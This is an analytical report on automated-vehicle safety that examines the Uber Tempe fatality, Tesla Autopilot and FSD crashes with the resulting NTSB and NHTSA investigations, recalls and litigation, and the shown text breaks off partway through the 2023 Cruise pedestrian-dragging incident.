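If hard braking on a dry road slows a vehicle at 8 metres per second squared, the Waymo vehicle needed about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. A driver who began to brake a quarter of a second later would have travelled another two metres at 17 mph and hit the child at about 14 mph, which matches the company's figure. The impact speed would have been about 10 mph with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and nearly 17 mph with a delay of 0.4 seconds. The Waymo vehicle's whole advantage therefore comes from braking a fraction of a second earlier, and human reaction times vary by more than that.

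The assumed starting speed matters even more. The model has the human driver travelling at the robotaxi's 17 mph, but a careful person who saw a school and an SUV blocking the view might already have slowed down. On the same assumptions, a driver doing 10 mph at that point would have stopped before reaching the child, even after braking a quarter of a second later than the robotaxi. Waymo's comparison supports the claim that its vehicle reacted faster than an attentive person once the child appeared. It does not show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for that street, because the model assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed.

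## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe, 2018

When an ADS is not yet safe enough to drive alone, developers usually test it on public roads with a safety operator, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. This makes the operator the last safeguard. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for five of the preceding six seconds.

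The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own ADS, including a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full lap, that is some 560,000 miles, far too few to estimate the rate of fatal crashes.

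The SUV was operating within its ODD. Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph, by day or night, on mapped roads other than highways, and ruled out heavy rain and snow. That night the road was dry and lit. The limits did not exclude streets where people cross away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber trained operators for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks.

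The NTSB said the system was designed to operate at Level 4, while *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, classed it as Level 3. Either way, Vasquez had to supervise it throughout, as a Level 2 driver would.

### The last six seconds

The vehicle's own records show how the software classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
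|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; first detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
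| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; steering round is no longer possible; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The SUV had begun to slow earlier only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

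Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, treated it as new, and usually predicted that it would stay where it was. If the classification stayed the same, the software could base its prediction on the object's recent movement and a goal typical of that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

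The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a correct classification alone might not have helped. It assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 47 metres from the point of collision 2.5 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. A correct prediction at that moment would still have prevented the crash.

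### Why Uber suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. If braking within those limits could then prevent the collision, the vehicle braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

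According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the vehicle would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times in the previous 18 months. The crash records do not show whether false braking caused any of those collisions.

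The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might make technical sense in a developmental system, but it objected to combining the delay with not braking once a crash had become unavoidable. The vehicle also did not alert the operator when the delay began, although Uber was relying on her to act during it.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference in Tempe. At the fastest rate at which braking was allowed to increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, immediate braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the faster increase in braking that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 25 mph.

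The NTSB does not explain why the system discarded tracking history or why it did not expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. Uber may have discarded the history because old positions can mislead if they belong to a different object. It may have limited where the system expected pedestrians because a vehicle that expected everyone at the roadside to step out would brake constantly. Uber could tolerate the errors from both choices as long as the operator was ready to correct them.

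### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians. Uber's vehicles switched them off whenever the ADS was on. Volvo and Uber considered Volvo's systems incompatible with the ADS because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

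Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The SUV avoided her in 17 variations, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. The SUV was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed Volvo specified for its pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the situation on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would probably have saved Herzberg's life or at least greatly reduced the impact.

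Uber had also dropped the second operator. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the operator in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more vehicles. That operator had to look away from the road to make a note, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard she missed or see her using a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

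Uber's supervision of its operators was also weak. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators this way who had broken the ban on phones. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a disciplinary policy that prescribed dismissal for any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle, but Uber dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

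The company therefore knew that some operators used phones, and it had the equipment to find out how many. It had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the safety of road-test operations.

### What an attentive operator could have done

Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television programme from 9:16 p.m. until after the crash. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction then.

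The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. This estimate allows for a bend in the road, on which even a careful driver might not have been looking towards her. The crash looks hard to avoid in video from the vehicle because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the cameras suggested.

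Vasquez could respond to a timely warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### How well people monitor automation

Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the operator's predicament 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. She argued that engineers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate. They also ask the operator to check a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator can. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so automatic alarms would have to monitor for rare faults. Uber relied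 on its operators to handle emergencies that exceeded the software's braking limits, but gave them no timely alarm.

The half-hour figure goes back to experiments that Norman Mackworth conducted for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and were asked to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

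Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose work the NTSB cites, studied people supervising automation. Volunteers performed two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored simulated engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only monitored the engine performed well in both conditions, which supports leaving the note-taking to a second person.

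Faults occurred far more often in these experiments than fatal hazards do on the road, so the percentages do not apply directly to driving. But the results suggest that improving the software makes the operator's job harder. The same problem affects drivers who supervise automation in consumer cars.

Vasquez's phone began streaming a programme before the SUV reached a public road, so a decline in attention during the trip cannot explain why it was playing. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and may have come to believe that looking away was safe. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

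### How the NTSB and the courts assigned responsibility

The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because Vasquez, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the ADS. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. These findings do not determine legal liability.

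Arizona's rules also relied on the operator. From 1 March 2018, a company testing a vehicle with nobody inside had to state in writing that the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition, but a company with an operator on board did not have to submit anything. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts review it before allowing tests. It found that by late 2019 the state had not changed its requirements. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018 that asked for a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph.

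In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that the NTSB was right to describe the loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many routine trips, but wrong to then name the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. His objection is strong with regard to prevention, because Uber could change the braking, staffing and supervision for every vehicle, whereas replacing Vasquez would have left the next operator with the same task. But the research shows that lapses are likely, not that an operator will inevitably watch television, and Vasquez knew that Uber prohibited phones. Her conduct was a serious breach of duty, and Uber should have expected some operators to commit one.

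Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, in September 2020. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

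### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Streetsblog USA reported that the company acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job was. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it put two people in each vehicle. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. It also created a separate safety department.

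Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on alongside the ADS. The two systems had been incompatible, but Uber solved this in less than a year by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

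Uber ran the revised software on the sensor data from Tempe and reported that the software would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. This shows that the changes addressed the known failure, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it stopped suppressing braking. By then, Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, where braking distance is less than a third of that at 45 mph, so the software had more time to confirm a hazard before braking hard.

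## Tesla Autopilot and operating limits that were not enforced

Uber employed trained operators to supervise its software on public roads, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to do this. Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which sets the car's speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise throughout.

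Tesla restricted the use of Autopilot in two ways, which the NTSB calls hard and soft constraints. The software enforces hard constraints. For example, Autopilot does not engage until the driver fastens the seat belt. Soft constraints are instructions in the owner's manual or on the screen. The most important limit in Autopilot's ODD, the type of road, was mostly a soft constraint, so drivers could ignore it.

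### Three fatal crashes

| | Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with ordinary junctions | Freeway, at an exit with worn lane lines | Highway with a median, crossed by traffic from a farm driveway |
| Tesla's stated limits | Highways with entry and exit ramps | Divided highways with clear lane lines and no cross-traffic | No cross-traffic, in Tesla's notice for the 2017 Model X |
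| What the software allowed | Autopilot at up to 90 mph | Autopilot at up to 90 mph | Autopilot at 69 mph |
| What the car hit | Side of a semitrailer, at 74 mph | Damaged crash cushion, at 71 mph | Side of a semitrailer, at 69 mph |

At Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S, which passed under the trailer and lost its roof. Tesla had written in the manual that Autosteer was for roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". US Highway 27A, where the crash happened, has a median but no such ramps. Tesla's software treated a road with a centre divider as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph there, even if other traffic could cross. Earlier in the trip, on an undivided road, it would have held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. The software could therefore already set different limits for different roads, but it did not enforce the one in the manual.

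The car's driver set his speed to 74 mph and did not touch the controls again in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It lists Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's own guidance.

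The Mountain View crash was different because it happened on a freeway, the type of road for which Tesla intended Autosteer. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the Model X was following another car when, 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned it left into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit. Two seconds later the software no longer detected a car ahead and accelerated the Model X from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car gave no warning and did not brake for the crash cushion at the end of the triangle, an obstacle its collision-avoidance systems were not built to detect.

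Before drivers could enable Autosteer, they had to accept a notice advising against its use where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". One line beside the triangle was badly worn, and Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the stronger line on the other side. The limit in the notice was therefore relevant, but only the driver could apply it, and doing so meant judging the condition of the paint at 65 mph.

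He was probably playing a game on his phone. Four days before the crash, he had told a friend that Autopilot had almost taken him into the same median. Records show that in two earlier incidents, apparently at the same place, he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and his failure to respond, and listed ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. It also found that he would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had hit 11 days earlier.

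The Delray Beach crash happened almost three years after the one at Williston and closely resembled it. A truck left a farm driveway without stopping, and the driver of a Model 3 neither braked nor steered away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again cites the truck driver's failure to yield, the car driver's inattention and Autopilot's design. It adds Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers impose such limits.

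### Who decides where Autopilot may be used

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla told the board that such operating limits did not apply to Level 2 because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system.

Tesla's answer is consistent with J3016, which makes the driver responsible for staying within the ODD at Level 2. Tesla also put more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations in the Model X manual, and drivers received an instruction to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched the system on.

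The NTSB objected that people would foreseeably use Autopilot wherever it worked, and that crashes would continue as long as Tesla allowed this. In 2020, it classified Tesla's response as unacceptable. The NTSB's argument is the stronger one, because J3016 assigns roles without establishing whether people can perform them. A restriction was also feasible, since General Motors had introduced Super Cruise in 2017, a Level 2 system that works only on highways the company has mapped.

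Limiting Autopilot to roads with ramps would have prevented its use at Williston and Delray Beach, but not at Mountain View. There, the software would have had to recognise that it could no longer follow the lane reliably. Tesla took a step towards this in June 2018 by adding an immediate hands-on-wheel alert for unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not determine whether the alert would have prevented the Mountain View crash.

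The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas NHTSA can require a recall when it finds a safety defect. In 2020 the NTSB criticised NHTSA for waiting for problems to occur. It was still pressing for action on driver engagement and appropriate operating limits in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas using Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By the end of August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators sorted these crashes.

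| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
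| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three categories. The 13 fatal crashes among them killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109. Investigators could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

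Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in low-traction conditions, but the software kept steering in them, and cars crashed on slippery roads.

The 111 crashes involving accidental disengagement had a different cause. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on. Some drivers apparently did not realise that the car was no longer steering itself. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Level 2 systems from other manufacturers suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

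NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency attributed the gap to a weak system for keeping drivers engaged, combined with permissive operating limits. It considered Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers it compared. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

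### The December 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, but acknowledged in the filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a wireless software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

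The update changed driver supervision more than it changed the ODD. Drivers could still use Autosteer on roads with cross-traffic, subject to closer checks, so Tesla had not adopted the restriction the NTSB had proposed six years earlier.

When NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked. The agency cited its own preliminary test results and crashes in cars that had already received the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. Regulators later had to assess whether software remedies worked at Waymo too.

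### How a car checks on its driver

Autopilot originally judged a driver's attention with a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The weight of a hand often registers, but a light, balanced grip may not. If the system detects no torque for a set period, it shows a message, then sounds a chime, and eventually slows the car to a stop in its lane. Pressing a wheel button or using the turn signal also restarts the timer.

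The timer allowed long gaps between detections of the driver's hands. During the Williston trip, the NTSB found that Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on. The driver received seven visual warnings and six chimes, and responded each time before the system escalated further. At Mountain View, because the car was following another vehicle at over 45 mph, the first alert would have come only after three minutes without torque on the steering wheel. At 65 mph, a car covers more than three miles in that time. The driver repeatedly took his hands off the wheel in the last 15 minutes, but never for long enough to trigger a warning.

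European rules at the time required a visual warning within 15 seconds and an audible one within 30, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied. Tesla therefore chose to use longer intervals in the United States, even though the technology allowed shorter ones. It shortened them after the crashes, but in 2020 a driver at 25 mph could still go 60 seconds without an alert.

Even a short timer does not show whether a driver is paying attention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in 2022, it described 11 crashes at emergency scenes in which drivers took no evasive action in the final two to five seconds. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, the data indicated that all 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, and four received no attention warning.

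Camera-based monitoring comes closer to measuring attention. A camera faces the driver, often with infrared light so it works at night, and software estimates the direction of the head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for more than a few seconds, the car sounds an alert. Uber installed such a system after the Tempe crash, and Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers in 2021. Sunglasses or an unusual posture can make these estimates wrong. Camera images also cannot show whether a driver looking at a hazard understands that the car will not respond to it.

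### Experiments with drivers under partial automation

The vigilance research behind the Tempe findings mostly used laboratory displays, but researchers have since tested drivers in cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. Then the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

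Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The researchers concluded that these drivers had come to expect the car to deal with the obstacle, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits.

The result is a problem for any remedy that relies only on better alerts, even though a test track differs from a commute and drivers may not have thought a garbage bag worth braking for. A driver can pass both the torque-sensor and camera checks and still respond too late, which strengthens the case for also limiting where the system operates.

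Drivers' habits also change over longer periods. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 drivers, ten of whom had a Volvo with lane centring. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the initial warnings. Drivers learned to respond faster, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things. Both samples are small, and neither study can show how often such lapses lead to a crash.

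In an experiment that NHTSA published in 2015 and the NTSB cites, drivers were more attentive when the car prompted them after two seconds of inattention than after seven. When the car drifted unexpectedly out of its lane, alerts that used two senses, such as sight and sound, were more effective than alerts that used one.

### Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also steers through junctions and along city streets, but it is still Level 2 in the cars Tesla sells to the public. It relies on cameras rather than radar, which Tesla stopped using in 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse.

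NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility, including one in which a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then it covered nine incidents and 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

The investigation concerns a hard constraint that may not work. FSD includes "degradation detection" software, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures partly share a cause, because the glare that hides a car from the cameras can also hide the evidence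 that something is missing. A second type of sensor could provide an independent check. Tesla has updated the detection software, but according to NHTSA the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of Electrek's reporting, describes one request for material connected to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The agency thinks the document may show that Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system, though the title alone is poor evidence of that. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

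An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or be closed without one. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade to an engineering analysis means NHTSA has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. Outsiders can check little of what NHTSA found because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

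### Traffic-law violations

A second investigation concerns driving in ordinary conditions. On 9 October 2025, NHTSA announced a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after reports that cars had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic (新浪网, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026). The agency began with 58 incidents and had counted about 80 by the time it wrote to Tesla that December.

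Tesla sells FSD for city driving, which includes traffic lights and lane directions, so restricting it to suitable roads would not solve this problem. The investigation must determine whether the software performs adequately in its intended conditions, and whether drivers have enough warning to stop it when it does not. If a car stops correctly at a red light but then sets off before the light turns green, the driver has very little time to react.

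### The Florida verdict

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered who should pay damages when a driver misuses a system that allows the misuse. The case arose from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019, when George McGee, driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged, dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

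The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop people using it elsewhere. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and prevented the car from braking for the junction. He had also admitted that he was not watching the road.

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

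The jury held McGee mainly responsible but found that Tesla had also contributed, rejecting the position that the driver's responsibility excludes the manufacturer's. The verdict does not establish that Autopilot is defective in general, since another jury could weigh similar facts differently.

### What the crash data cannot show

It can be hard to attribute a crash to Autopilot, as McGee's use of the accelerator shows. In a more recent case, a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden the system. A count of crashes "involving Autopilot" may include such a case even though the software was no longer controlling the car's speed.

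Many other crashes are never counted. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and it mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If crashes on Autopilot are similar, Tesla's automatic reports miss about four in five of them. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they probably hear of even fewer. Tesla's higher total therefore does not show that its system crashes more often. NHTSA acknowledged this and based its finding on how avoidable the crashes were, not on crash rates.

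FSD has a similar reporting problem. Tesla told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify crashes consistently because of limitations in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting in the reduced-visibility investigation.

Mileage is the other missing figure. Tesla publishes the distance driven per airbag-level crash with and without Autopilot, but people use Autopilot disproportionately on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. In a hypothetical example, every car has one crash per million miles on freeways and three on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles are on freeways, there are 1.2 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 2.4 without it, so Autopilot appears to halve the risk even though it has no effect.

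A fair comparison would need miles and crashes for each type of road, with similar drivers and cars of similar age. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with automation switched on. By 2020 the NTSB had classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. EA22-002 can support the conclusion that many crashes on Autopilot were avoidable, but without those figures it can't be used to estimate whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents.

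## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

Uber and Tesla relied on a person in the driver's seat to correct the software. Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) acquired in 2016, ran robotaxis with no driver, so its software had to perform the fallback itself, including after a collision. The company began driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and charged for them from June 2022.

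On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. The robotaxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published together. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their findings into a single timeline and drew safety lessons that both firms had treated as outside their scope.

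### The two impacts

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The pedestrian entered that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

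| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | Software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
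| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise, and that California law requires drivers to take due care around anyone in a crosswalk. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for one. It predicted how each would move in relation to the robotaxi, and neither seemed about to enter its lane.

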